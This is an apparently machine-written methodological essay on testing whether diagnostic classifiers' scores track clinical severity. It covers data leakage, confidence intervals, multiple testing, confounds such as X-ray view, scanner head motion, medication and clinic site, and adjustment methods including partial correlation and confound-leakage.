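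It is better to report the group difference and the correlation among patients as separate results. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* (2026) does this for a measure of damage to a brain circuit, which is not a trained classifier's score. Depressed patients scored .99 standard deviations higher than controls on this measure, and among the patients it correlated .27 with the Hamilton scale.

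### Scoring people the model has not seen

The calculation should use held-out predictions, where each person's score comes from a model that wasn't trained on their data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the sample into parts, train on all but one, score the people in the remaining part, and repeat until everyone has a score. A cleaner option is to apply a finished classifier to a new sample. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, trained an Alzheimer's classifier on North American scans and then applied it, without retraining, to 722 people in China.

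Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. In speech research this often happens because researchers cut each recording into segments and split the segments at random, which puts the same speaker in both the training and test sets. The model can then recognise the voice and repeat the label it learned for that speaker. This widens the gap *a* between the groups and so increases the pooled correlation. Patients, however, all have the same label, so memorising it pushes all their scores towards 1 and may hide a real ranking by severity.

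Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, looked for leakage in 25 studies of depression detection from audio and judged that 12 had leakage or were at high risk of it. For about four of the 12, the evidence is indirect, such as training and validation curves that "match suspiciously". Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, confirmed leakage in 6 of 66 studies that estimated depression severity from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They could not rule it out in another 16 because those studies were poorly documented.

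To measure the effect, Sha and colleagues took recordings of people reading the same short passage and split each one in half. They used a very simple classifier that finds the five most similar recordings in the training data and takes a majority vote on the label. It always trained on first halves and was tested on second halves. In one condition the test speakers were all new, and in the other the model could have trained on the first half of the same person's recording. These are the averages over 50 runs:

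| | New speakers | Speakers overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .65 | .67 |
| Sensitivity | .42 | .60 |
| Specificity | .68 | .68 |
| Youden's *J* | .11 | .28 |

Youden's *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1. Leakage more than doubled *J* but hardly changed the accuracy, because only a small share of the speakers were depressed. A *J* of .28 is still poor. Leakage inflated performance even with a crude model and identical words, but the experiment doesn't show that leakage alone could produce the near-perfect results in some of the 25 studies. Sha and colleagues argue that their test was conservative, since many short segments from each speaker would give a model more chances to recognise the speaker's voice.

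The other common problem is relying on a single run. Training involves random choices, such as which people go into the test set, and a number called the seed fixes them. Across 50 seeds, the accuracy of the same simple classifier ranged from .50 to .76. Only one of the 25 audio studies used several seeds, and Danylenko and Unold found that 54 of their 66 studies relied on a single run. A correlation with severity can also vary with the seed, and a researcher who tries several seeds and reports only the best result will overstate the correlation.

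Researchers can address this by repeating the whole procedure with many seeds, keeping each person's data entirely in training or entirely in testing in each run. They can then average each person's held-out scores over the runs and correlate the averages with severity. Yamashita and colleagues did something similar when they averaged the outputs of 100 classifiers for each person in their second dataset. In cross-validation, a different model scores each part of the sample, and one model may give everyone higher scores than another would. This adds noise to the ranking of patients, which averaging reduces. The paper should also report how much the correlation varied from run to run.

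Sha and colleagues then tested whether detection from audio still works without these errors. They used Bridge2AI, a public collection of voice data from 833 people at five specialty clinics in North America. About 13% of those with a depression score had 10 or more on the PHQ-9. For depression, three standard classifiers reached average *J* values of .08, .01 (a random forest) and .02, and a neural network that processed the recordings as a sequence reached 0. The random forest was right 78% of the time, but labelling everyone healthy would be right 87% of the time.

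Eleven voice features suggested by earlier research had correlations with depression between −.08 and .08. The researchers used the yes-or-no label instead of the questionnaire total, so they did not test severity. Splitting a scale at a point that only 13% of people exceed shrinks a correlation by roughly a third, so the correlations with severity might be a little larger, but probably still small.

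This null result should count heavily against claims that ordinary classifiers can detect depression from any recording, but less against the idea that speech carries any signs of depression. The main results come from people reading a set passage aloud, which leaves little room for slow answers or long pauses. The clinics also recruited people with voice and neurological disorders, whose effects on the voice could mask those of depression, and the researchers did not tune their models. They say speech may still have practical relevance.

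### From the score to the correlation

Many classifiers first compute an unbounded number, *z*, and then turn it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Three patients with *z* values of 3, 5 and 7 get probabilities of .953, .993 and .999. Their *z* values are evenly spaced, but the first two probabilities differ by .040 and the last two by only .006. Pearson's correlation, computed on the probabilities, then treats the last two patients as nearly identical. A confident classifier may give most patients a probability close to 1, which can lower the correlation with severity even when the two are strongly related.

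It is therefore better to use *z*, the score before it is converted to a probability. Lu and colleagues set cut-offs on the probabilities but used the unbounded score in statistical models because its distribution was closer to normal. If only the probabilities are available, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) recovers *z*, unless the software has rounded them to exactly 0 or 1. The conversion doesn't affect Spearman's correlation because it keeps people in the same order, though rounding can still create ties.

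The next step is to drop the controls. This narrows the range of severity, so the correlation will usually be lower than the pooled one (range restriction). A partial correlation that adjusts for diagnosis also removes the gap between the groups, but it mixes the patients' correlation with that of the controls, most of whom score near the bottom of the scale. In Yamashita and colleagues' data, the correlation among controls was .13 in one dataset and −.13 in the other. Both were statistically significant despite their opposite signs, which suggests that neither means much. A paper that reports the correlation among controls should report it separately.

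Each patient should also count only once. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe ten people measured before and after a treatment. With ten data points, a correlation must reach .63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researchers enter all twenty measurements as if they came from twenty people, the threshold falls to .44. They could instead average each person's measurements or use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for the similarity between measurements of the same person. Lu and colleagues, who had 1,105 scans from 722 participants, used such a model to compare diagnostic groups, then checked the results using only each person's last scan.

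### Confidence intervals and multiple tests

A correlation from a few dozen patients is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, has three steps:

1. Convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), whose sampling error is close to normal. (This *z* has nothing to do with the classifier's.)
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of patients.
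3. Convert both ends back to correlations.

For *r* = .30 with 40 patients, *z* is .310 and the margin is 1.96/√37 = .322. The interval for *z* runs from −.013 to .632, which converts back to correlations from −.01 to .56. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Estimating a correlation of .30 to within .1 either way would take about 320 patients. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of .72 among 17 autistic participants. Its interval runs from .37 to .89, so it is good evidence of a relationship but poor evidence of its strength.

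False positives also tend to be larger correlations in small samples. When Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated measures, the correlations that reached significance by chance were between about .5 and .75 with 15 people, and between .2 and .25 with 100. A large correlation in a small study is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because any correlation that reaches significance in a small sample has to be large.

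The interval matters just as much for null results. In *A frontotemporal dementia–like phenotype in schizophrenia* (2026), researchers scored 76 people with schizophrenia using a classifier for a form of dementia that changes behaviour. The score correlated .12 with negative symptoms, which is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −.11 to .34, so a modest relationship remains possible. Comparisons between groups need the same caution. As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a significant correlation among patients and a non-significant one among controls do not show that the two correlations differ. Researchers need to test the difference directly.

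Fisher's interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling patients. It assumes a fixed classifier, so it leaves out the variation between seeds. It can also mislead when a few patients with extreme values largely determine the correlation. In that case, the bootstrap, which recomputes the correlation on many random resamples of the patients, usually gives a more trustworthy interval.

Testing many subscales calls for a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. The hard part is counting every test. Six classifiers, each compared with eight subscales, make 48 tests, even if the paper presents them one questionnaire at a time.

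### Three analyses with one name

Papers use phrases such as "consistent with clinical severity" for three different analyses. Some researchers correlate the diagnostic classifier's own score with severity, as Yamashita and colleagues did. Others compare the patients the classifier labelled correctly with those it mislabelled. Still others train a new model to predict severity from the same kind of input. This last analysis does not test the diagnostic classifier, because the new model may rely on entirely different features.

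Comparing correctly and wrongly classified patients tests the classifier but loses information, because a patient just over the cut-off counts the same as one far beyond it. If a classifier gets 80% of patients right and its scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .30 between score and severity shrinks to about .21 when the researcher uses only "right" and "wrong". Detecting the smaller correlation takes about twice as many patients. A more accurate classifier also leaves fewer wrongly classified patients to compare.

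Yassin, Nakatani and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning classification using neuroimaging data in schizophrenia, autism, ultra-high risk*, used this design. They had brain scans from 64 people with schizophrenia, 36 autistic people and 106 controls, and trained six types of classifier on measures such as the thickness of the cortex. They coded each patient as 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated this code with clinical scales. For autism these were the Autism Diagnostic Interview–Revised (ADI-R), an interview with a parent or carer, and the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire. Higher scores mean more signs of autism on both. Six results were significant after correction:

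| Classifier | Subscale | Mean if correct | Mean if wrong | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ADI-R repetitive behaviour | 5.5 | 3.6 | .021 |
| Logistic regression | AQ attention to detail | 7.2 | 5.2 | .03 |
| Support vector machine | ADI-R communication | 12.9 | 10.4 | .024 |
| Support vector machine | ADI-R repetitive behaviour | 5.6 | 3.4 | .006 |
| Support vector machine | AQ imagination | 6.6 | 8.2 | .015 |
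| Decision tree | ADI-R social | 10.9 | 18.5 | .036 |

Yassin and colleagues describe all three classifiers as highly consistent with clinical severity. But the associations in the last two rows are in the wrong direction. The decision tree tended to miss the people with the *most* social difficulties, and by a wide margin. A significant result in the unexpected direction is evidence against the claim that the classifier tracks severity.

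The *p*-values are also too small, because the researchers seem to have counted predictions instead of people, so one person could be counted several times. The test statistics for logistic regression imply 48 observations, but the study had only 36 autistic participants. Based on the published accuracy figures, each test set seems to have held between five and nine autistic people, and adding these up over the six successful runs of logistic regression gives 48. The same sum for the support vector machine gives 41, which also matches its test statistics.

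The correction for multiple tests was also lenient. The corrected values match the uncorrected *p*-values multiplied by three for the ADI-R and by five for the AQ, the number of subscales in each. Multiplying by 48, for all eight subscales and all six classifiers, would raise the smallest *p*-value to about .08. Bonferroni's correction is too strict for related tests like these, but the lenient correction and the repeated counting together leave little reason to trust any single row.

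In schizophrenia, the decision tree's results were associated with PANSS negative symptoms, general symptoms and the total score before correction, but no correlation with the PANSS remained significant afterward. This null result is also weak evidence, because the test sets seem to have included only 11 to 17 people with schizophrenia each.

Training a new model to predict severity only tests whether the input contains information about severity. A classifier might separate patients from controls using an artefact in their scans, while a second model trained on the same scans detects real signs of severity. The second model's success would then be no evidence for the classifier.

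This design is also vulnerable to leakage, and more directly so, because the model can memorise each person's severity score. Danylenko and Unold trained models to predict PHQ-8 scores from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, with and without overlap between the speakers in training and validation. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for giving everyone the average score, and negative for anything worse. For audio, the validation *R*² was −.25 with new speakers and .26 with overlapping ones. On a further set of people who were in neither training nor validation, *R*² was −.06 for the models trained without overlap and −.25 for those trained with it. So leakage made a useless model look moderately successful and made its predictions for new people worse.

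Most studies of this kind report only the average error, which would have hidden the failure. Without leakage, the audio model was off by about 5.0 points on new people, similar to several published results, but predicting the training average for everyone was off by only 5.1. Even a clearly positive *R*² would need to be broken down by group, because in a sample that mixes depressed and healthy people, a model can achieve that just by telling the two groups apart.

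## How a confound can make the score rise with severity

Computing the correlation only among patients removes the difference between patients and controls, but irrelevant variables that differ among patients can still affect the result. Such a variable usually has to meet two conditions to make the score rise with severity. It must have differed between patients and controls in the training data, because otherwise the classifier would have had little reason to learn it, and it must also differ between mildly and severely ill patients. A microphone that a clinic used for every patient and no controls meets only the first condition.

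If a confound is the only link between score and severity, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between score and severity is the product of the confound's correlations with each. A confound that correlates .6 with the score and .5 with severity produces a correlation of .30. The product can't be larger than either correlation, so a confound that correlates .12 with severity can't by itself explain a correlation of .40 between score and severity, unless the researchers measured the confound so crudely that its real link with severity is much stronger.

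### Portable X-ray machines

In a standard chest X-ray, taken with the patient standing, the beam usually passes through the chest from back to front (a posteroanterior or PA view). In a portable X-ray of a bedridden patient, it usually passes from front to back (an anteroposterior or AP view).

Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, gathered 679 frontal chest X-rays, mostly of people with COVID-19 or another pneumonia. For many of the images they also recorded whether the patient needed intensive care at any point in the illness:

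| View | Images with a record | Patient needed intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 120 | 53 (44%) |
| AP, lying down | 100 | 89 (89%) |
| AP, other | 64 | 58 (91%) |

A model that detected only whether an image was PA or AP would correlate .49 with intensive care in this collection, without using any information about the lungs. Many papers would present a correlation of that size as good support for a classifier. The exact figure wouldn't carry over to an ordinary hospital, because the images came from publications and websites, which favour striking cases, and some patients supplied several images. Intensive care is also a crude measure of severity.

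Cohen and colleagues warned that lying down "drastically modifies the appearance" of the image, and they left the lying-down images out of most analyses. Nearly all the other AP images also came from patients who needed intensive care, so to predict intensive care they also dropped images of patients who were already receiving it. A model using 18 findings that another network had extracted from the images then reached an AUC of .81, but with only the four findings most typical of pneumonia the AUC was .55. Cohen and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to pneumonia may explain the difference. One of the other 14 findings is an enlarged heart, which the AP view exaggerates, so the view may still have influenced the predictions, though with 44 images this is no more than a possibility.

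*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of 112,104 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high in AP images as in PA images. The odds ratio was 1.66 for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 for an enlarged heart. The dataset had no measure of severity, so Yayan could not separate the effect of sicker people getting AP images from the effect of the view itself on what a radiologist sees. Doing so would require both views of the same patients.

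This matters only if models respond to the view, and there is good evidence that they do. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 large medical image models in pairs on 2,500 chest X-rays. How much two models agreed about an image depended more on its source dataset and view than on the 14 medical findings. This shows that the view is prominent information, but not that a diagnostic classifier would use it.

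Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested that directly. They selected real X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data was in an AP image and every normal heart in a PA image. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on new images with the same arrangement, but accuracy fell to about 40% when they swapped the views. A model that used only the view would have been wrong almost every time, so this one had probably learned something about hearts as well. The perfect link between view and diagnosis was artificial, and a model would presumably rely less on a weaker link in ordinary data.

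### Head movement in the scanner

Movement during a brain scan distorts the image, and people with neurological disorders tend to move more. For *Towards accurate and unbiased imaging-based differentiation of Parkinson’s disease, progressive supranuclear palsy*, Correia, Rittman and colleagues (2020) started with scans from 69 healthy controls and 123 patients. The patients had Parkinson's disease or one of two rarer disorders that doctors often mistake for it, progressive supranuclear palsy and corticobasal syndrome. The researchers excluded people whose scans showed too much motion, such as a shift of more than 3 mm between two images.

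Among the patients, 26% exceeded the motion limits, compared with 10% of the controls. The rate was 9% for Parkinson's disease, 28% for corticobasal syndrome and 37% for progressive supranuclear palsy. Movement makes grey matter look smaller than it is, which resembles the tissue loss these diseases cause. A classifier trained on unfiltered scans could therefore learn to detect movement while appearing to detect tissue loss. Correia and colleagues suspect that this inflated some of the near-perfect accuracies in earlier studies. Their own classifiers still beat chance in cross-validation after they matched the groups for motion, so the groups differed in more than movement.

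These figures compare different diseases, but a confound in the severity check has to vary among people with the *same* disease. *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI* (Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues, 2022) used functional MRI, which measures brain activity, to estimate how strongly the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together (functional connectivity). Among the 173 autistic children in its data, those with higher ADOS scores moved more in the scanner.

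Movement makes nearby regions look more connected and distant regions less connected, which is the pattern one theory of autism predicts. A classifier could learn this pattern from movement alone, and its score would then rise with the ADOS among autistic children.

*Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39 of 45 traits correlated with head movement in 7,270 children from a large US study. The correlations were all small, at most about .13, so by the product rule, movement alone could produce only a weak correlation between a brain-based score and any of those traits. But most of these children were not patients, and movement may correlate much more strongly with severity in a clinic.

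### Traces of treatment

Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and the treatment may be easier to detect than the disease. Patients on a ventilator have a breathing tube that is visible on a chest X-ray, so Cohen and colleagues removed images with a tube before testing whether a model could predict who would need a ventilator. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour and Fouhey, 2020) gives the example of pacemakers, which may be more common among patients with heart failure because of how hospitals treat the condition.

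In psychiatry, the confound is often medication. Antipsychotics can cause stiffness, slow movement and a flat facial expression. Controls don't take these drugs, so a classifier trained on video could learn to use the side effects to tell patients from controls. If sicker patients with schizophrenia take higher doses, that classifier would give them higher scores. The clinician's rating might rise too, since a flat expression caused by a drug is hard to tell from a negative symptom of the illness.

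Treatment can also hide a real relationship between score and severity. If a drug works, the patients on the highest doses may now be among the least ill but still have visible side effects. A classifier that picks up those side effects would then show a score that falls as severity rises, or no trend, even if it also used a real sign of the disease.

Some studies avoid the problem by restricting whom they recruit. Sato, Okada and colleagues (2023), in *Resting-state functional connectivity disruption between the left and right pallidum*, built a brain-scan classifier for depressive symptoms too mild for a diagnosis and excluded anyone who had received psychiatric drugs or psychological treatment in the past year. Excluding treated patients is harder with severe illness, because few severely ill patients are untreated and those few may be unusual. Nebel and colleagues asked children who took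 stimulants to stop the day before the visit and on the day itself, which works only for drugs whose effects wear off quickly.

### Age, education and the typical patient

Some variables affect both the classifier score and the severity score but aren't caused by the illness. In dementia research, education is one example. People with more schooling tend to do better on tests such as the MMSE and to use a wider vocabulary. If a classifier treats a narrow vocabulary as a sign of dementia, its score will correlate with the MMSE even among people whose brains are equally damaged.

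Age can work the same way. Jabbour and Fouhey found that neural networks could estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray with an AUC above .90. When they trained a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which the cases were mostly older people, its AUC was only .66 once age was no longer a reliable guide. A different training method reached .84, so the X-rays contained better signs of heart failure than the ones the standard network had relied on. If older patients also had more advanced disease, a score based on age would have risen with severity.

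Researchers often match patients and controls on age so that age doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, but age can still affect the severity check. Brains shrink with age as well as with dementia, so a classifier that detects shrinkage will tend to give older patients higher scores even if the two groups have the same average age. If older patients also do worse on the severity scale for reasons unrelated to dementia, such as poor hearing, the classifier's scores will correlate with severity partly because of age.

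Several such variables usually occur together, and Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) show in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* what happens when a model learns them as a group. They trained models to predict from functional connectivity whether a person had scored high or low on each of 16 cognitive tests. The models beat chance on 14 of the tests but made many errors, which weren't random. Across repeated runs with different training samples, the models nearly always classified most people correctly and nearly always misclassified a smaller group.

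The models' errors were correlated with people's education, which suggests that the models had detected more than the ability each test measures. More education went with more errors among people with low test scores (a correlation of .32) and fewer errors among people with high scores (−.33). Movement had the opposite pattern, with more movement going with fewer errors among low scorers (−.40) and more errors among high scorers (.48). Age, race and overall cognitive ability also predicted errors in both groups. Greene and colleagues treat race as a stand-in for unmeasured differences in people's circumstances, not as a cause.

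So the models had apparently learned a profile of the typical high scorer, who in these samples had more education and moved less. They failed for people who had a high score but not the rest of the profile. The link with overall ability is weaker evidence for this, because someone who does badly on one test but well on most others is a hard case for any model.

Greene and colleagues also found that a model trained on the misclassified people in one dataset did worse than chance on the correctly classified people in another, but worked when they reversed how it used the connections. This follows partly from how they formed the groups, because the people a model misclassifies are those whose connectivity fits the opposite class. The associations with education and movement are better evidence that the models had learned a profile. The models had also learned more than the profile, since in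 most cases connectivity was still related to the test score after the researchers controlled for all the other traits.

These models predicted cognitive scores, not diagnoses, but a diagnostic classifier could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the severely ill patients in a study are also older, less educated and more restless than the mildly ill ones. A score that follows any of these traits will rise with severity. Only patients who don't fit the pattern, such as a severely ill person who is young and keeps still, can help show which trait the score follows.

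### Clinics with different patients

A specialist hospital tends to see sicker patients than a local clinic and usually has different equipment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) contains the clearest measurements of how much a model can gain from these differences. The study's chest X-rays came from several institutions, including Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% did. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

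Neural networks could identify which hospital a test image came from over 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of .861 for pneumonia. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached .931 on the combined test images, but only .805 within Mount Sinai and .733 within the NIH. Much of its apparent performance therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

The same thing could happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

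Zech and colleagues studied whether patients had pneumonia, not how severe it was, but the arithmetic carries over. The formula for pooling patients and controls applies just as well to pooling patients from two clinics. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of patients, and those at the specialist clinic are on average 1 standard deviation more severely ill. Suppose also that the classifier gives them scores 2 standard deviations higher because it detects the clinic's scanner. With no relationship between score and severity inside either clinic, the correlation among all the patients is

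(2 × 1/4) / √((1 + 2²/4)(1 + 1²/4)) = .5/√2.5 = .32

Leaving out the controls does not prevent this. If the specialist clinic had supplied most of the training patients and few of the training controls, the classifier would have learned to give scans from that scanner high scores. A paper should therefore report how many patients and controls came from each site, and how severely ill each site's patients were.

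### When the rater responds to the same feature

The same confound can affect both the severity score and the classifier score. In an AP chest X-ray, the heart is farther from the detector, so it looks larger than it is. A radiologist who grades heart enlargement from that image may overrate it, and a classifier may respond to the same enlarged outline. If both happen, the two scores will agree even though both are wrong.

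This differs from ordinary criterion contamination because the model and the rater share an error, rather than information that may be relevant. Hiding the classifier score from the radiologist doesn't help, because the error comes from the image. An ultrasound of the heart would be a better standard, since the X-ray view can't influence it. Yayan's odds ratio of 1.19 for an enlarged heart suggests that the effect is modest in practice, and some of that association may arise because sicker patients really do have larger hearts.

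Cognitive tests have a similar weakness. Greene and colleagues point out that a person's score can depend on the language of the test, the quality of their schooling and their familiarity with the culture that produced the test. If a classifier's input also reflects these things, as speech does, the classifier can agree with the test for reasons unrelated to the illness.

### Symptom, nuisance or both

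Restlessness may be part of a child's condition, but it also spoils the scan. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

The argument for treating movement as a nuisance is that it badly distorts connectivity measurements. Kay and colleagues divided each child's scan into the moments with more movement and the moments with less. A trait such as body weight doesn't change during a scan, so its relationship with connectivity should be the same in both halves unless movement distorts it. After standard data cleaning, movement had inflated the relationship for 19 of the 45 traits and weakened it for 17, with some traits on both lists. When the researchers discarded every moment above a strict motion limit, only one relationship was still inflated, but the number of weakened ones did not fall. They also argue that head movement produced some early findings of weaker long-distance connections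 in autism. However, a child who starts to fidget may also be bored or anxious, so some of the difference between the halves may reflect real brain activity.

One objection to strict motion limits is that they remove many children from the data. Nebel and colleagues would have excluded 28.5% of the autistic children and 16.1% of the others under a lenient limit, and 81.0% and 60.1% under a strict one. The autistic children who remained tended to be older, with milder social difficulties and better motor control. A severity check on those children covers a narrower range of severity, so it may miss a real relationship, and its result may not apply to the children with the greatest difficulties. Sato and colleagues corrected for head movement, but their groups still differed in it. They add that the tendency to move may have its own basis in the brain. *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal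 altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS* reports its results at three different motion limits, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

Both sides have a point, because the child really does move, but the apparent weakening of long-distance connections is a distortion produced by the scanner. A classifier that uses this distortion may correctly identify many autistic children, but the claim that it has found a difference in their brain connections would be false.

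It also helps to ask whether a variable is an outside influence or an effect of the illness. Age affects both the brain and the test score, so the correlation it produces is not evidence that a classifier detects the illness. In Parkinson's disease, however, the illness itself slows the hand, a video records the slow movement, and the classifier's score rises. Researchers who statistically adjust for slowed movement therefore remove part of the disease's own effect from the correlation between the classifier's score and severity.

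Portable X-ray machines don't fit neatly into either category. They too lie on a path from illness to score, since severe illness leads staff to use them and they change the image. But that path depends on a staff decision, so if the hospital changed its rules for when to use the machines, the scores would change without any patient getting better or worse.

Whether a variable is a problem therefore depends on the classifier's purpose. A wrist sensor meant to monitor Parkinson's disease should measure slowed movement. In a brain scan meant to reveal tissue loss, blur from head movement is an error, even if it tracks severity well. A screening tool for autism could in principle use restlessness, but in Nebel and colleagues' data, children with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder also moved more, so restlessness would not distinguish the two conditions well. A clinic could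 also measure restlessness without an MRI scanner.

Zech and colleagues similarly point out that an X-ray model that relies on common medical practice, such as the use of portable machines for sicker patients, may work in many hospitals and still have little clinical value. A hospital could reasonably use the type of X-ray machine to help forecast demand for intensive care beds. But a doctor choosing which of twenty bedside X-rays to read first would learn nothing from the type of machine, because all twenty came from portable ones.

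## Adjusting for confounds and following patients over time

Researchers who have measured a suspected confound can estimate how much of the correlation between classifier score and severity would remain without it. The simplest tool is the partial correlation, which describes how two variables relate among people who are alike on a third.

### Partial correlation

Suppose the classifier score correlates .36 with severity among patients, and each of the two correlates .60 with how much the patients moved in the scanner. The formula is:

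partial correlation = (*r*(score, severity) − *r*(score, motion) × *r*(severity, motion)) / √((1 − *r*(score, motion)²)(1 − *r*(severity, motion)²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that motion would produce by itself. The denominator rescales the result, because motion also accounts for part of the variation in score and severity. With these figures:

(.36 − .60 × .60) / √((1 − .36)(1 − .36)) = 0/.64 = 0

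So among patients who moved equally, a higher score would not go with greater severity.

This works only if the researchers measured motion well. If their measure has a reliability of .70, random error multiplies each of its correlations by √.70, or .84, so the two correlations with motion fall from .60 to .50. The correlation between score and severity is still .36. The same calculation now gives:

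(.36 − .25) / (1 − .25) = about .14

Motion still explains the entire correlation, but the adjusted result suggests that the classifier has detected something other than motion. With about 190 patients, a partial correlation of .14 would be statistically significant, and a larger sample would make this false positive more likely.

If the reliability is known, researchers can divide the two correlations with motion by √.70 before using the formula, which brings the answer back to 0. A wrong guess leaves part of the error in place; assuming a reliability of .80, for example, still gives about .07. Reporting the partial correlation for several plausible reliabilities is sensible, especially for confounds that are hard to measure, such as lifetime exposure to a drug or quality of schooling.

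### Matching, stratifying and adjusting

Only some of the variables that affect the input need to be adjusted for. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose link with the target differs between the sample and the population in which the model will be used. By that definition, age could be a confound in a study that happened to recruit older patients and younger controls, but not in one where age and diagnosis were related in the same way as in the clinic.

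Matching controls for a confound by comparing people who are alike on it. For a severity check, researchers could pair each severely ill patient with a mildly ill one of the same age who moved a similar amount. Unlike the partial correlation, matching has the advantage of not assuming that age or motion has a linear effect, but it loses the data from patients who can't be matched. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, points out that this is a particular problem in smartphone studies, where participants select themselves and the groups can be badly unbalanced.

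Dropping people after data collection can also distort the result. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* tested this by predicting people's sex from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Both matching people on brain size after data collection and regressing brain size out of the data strongly biased the apparent performance. Matching may do this partly by discarding the people who are hardest to classify.

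Stratifying keeps more of the sample. Researchers divide patients into bands, such as low, medium and high motion, compute the correlation in each band and average the results. Stratifying suits confounds with natural categories, such as the clinic. In the earlier example of two clinics with different scanners and different patients, the pooled correlation was .32, but the correlation within each clinic was 0. Patients in the same age or motion band still differ somewhat, and stratifying by several variables at once soon leaves few patients in each group.

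Another approach is to adjust the inputs for the confound before training. Researchers regress each input, such as the strength of one brain connection, on the confound and subtract the predicted part. To avoid leakage, they should fit the regression on the training set alone and then apply it to the test set.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, argue that regressing confounds out of each input separately is not enough, because a model can still learn confound information that the regression cannot remove. For example, motion might change how two connections vary together without changing the average of either. They propose adjusting the model's predictions instead, by measuring how well the confounds alone explain the outcome and then how much the predictions add.

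In the example with poorly measured motion, motion explains about 25% of the variance in severity, and adding the classifier score raises this to about 27%. For a severity check, this approach is usually the best of the four because it needs no retraining and deals with one score per person instead of thousands of inputs. It doesn't repair the classifier, so a model that relies on motion will still rely on it in the clinic. Measurement error in the confound affects this approach as much as it affects the partial correlation, which is a simple version of the same method.

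### When cleaning the inputs adds the confound

Removing a confound's effects from the inputs can even add information about the confound to them. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* with speech recordings from 126 people, half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected ADHD with an AUC of .71. After the researchers removed the effects of age, sex, education and depression scores from the 6,016 speech features, the AUC rose to .86.

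Removing a confound can uncover a signal that it was masking. To test whether that had happened here, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every feature among the participants, so that the features held no information about who had ADHD, and then removed the effect of the depression scores. The AUC was still .84, because the removal step had leaked depression scores into the features, and those scores correlated .61 with having ADHD.

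A simple example has a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, and a yes-or-no confound. Suppose 50% of depressed people have the feature and 48% of other people do. Subtracting each group's average turns the values into .50 and −.50 for depressed people, and .52 and −.48 for everyone else. A decision tree splits data at cut-offs, so it can separate these values and identify every depressed person. Features with skewed distributions can cause similar leakage. Hamdan and colleagues found the problem even though they estimated the regressions inside the training folds. They found no such leakage in linear models, but they do not rule it out.

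An ADHD classifier cleaned in this way might give higher scores to people who are more depressed. Its scores could then correlate with an ADHD scale simply because depression also impairs concentration.

Researchers who clean a model's inputs should therefore also report the results without cleaning. *Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD* (2025) reports both, and the AUC differed by no more than .05. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025), predictions were slightly worse without cleaning, which the researchers took as a sign of leakage. Shuffling the features gives stronger evidence, but it can fail to detect leakage, as the simple shuffle did in one of Hamdan and colleagues' own simulations.

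### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for a symptom, such as slowed movement in the earlier Parkinson's example, is over-adjustment. If slowness correlates .60 with both score and severity, and is the only link between them, their partial correlation is again 0, even though the classifier has detected a real symptom. The calculation is the same for a symptom as for a nuisance variable, so choosing what to adjust for depends on knowing what causes what.

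Adjustment can also create a correlation. Imagine that a classifier responds to flat voices, that flatness has nothing to do with severity in this group, and that doctors raise the dose both for patients with severe symptoms and for patients who merely sound flat. If dose correlates .50 with each, adjusting for it gives:

(0 − .50 × .50) / (1 − .25) = −.33

Among patients on the same dose, those with flatter voices tend to have milder symptoms, because something else must explain why their doctors chose that dose.

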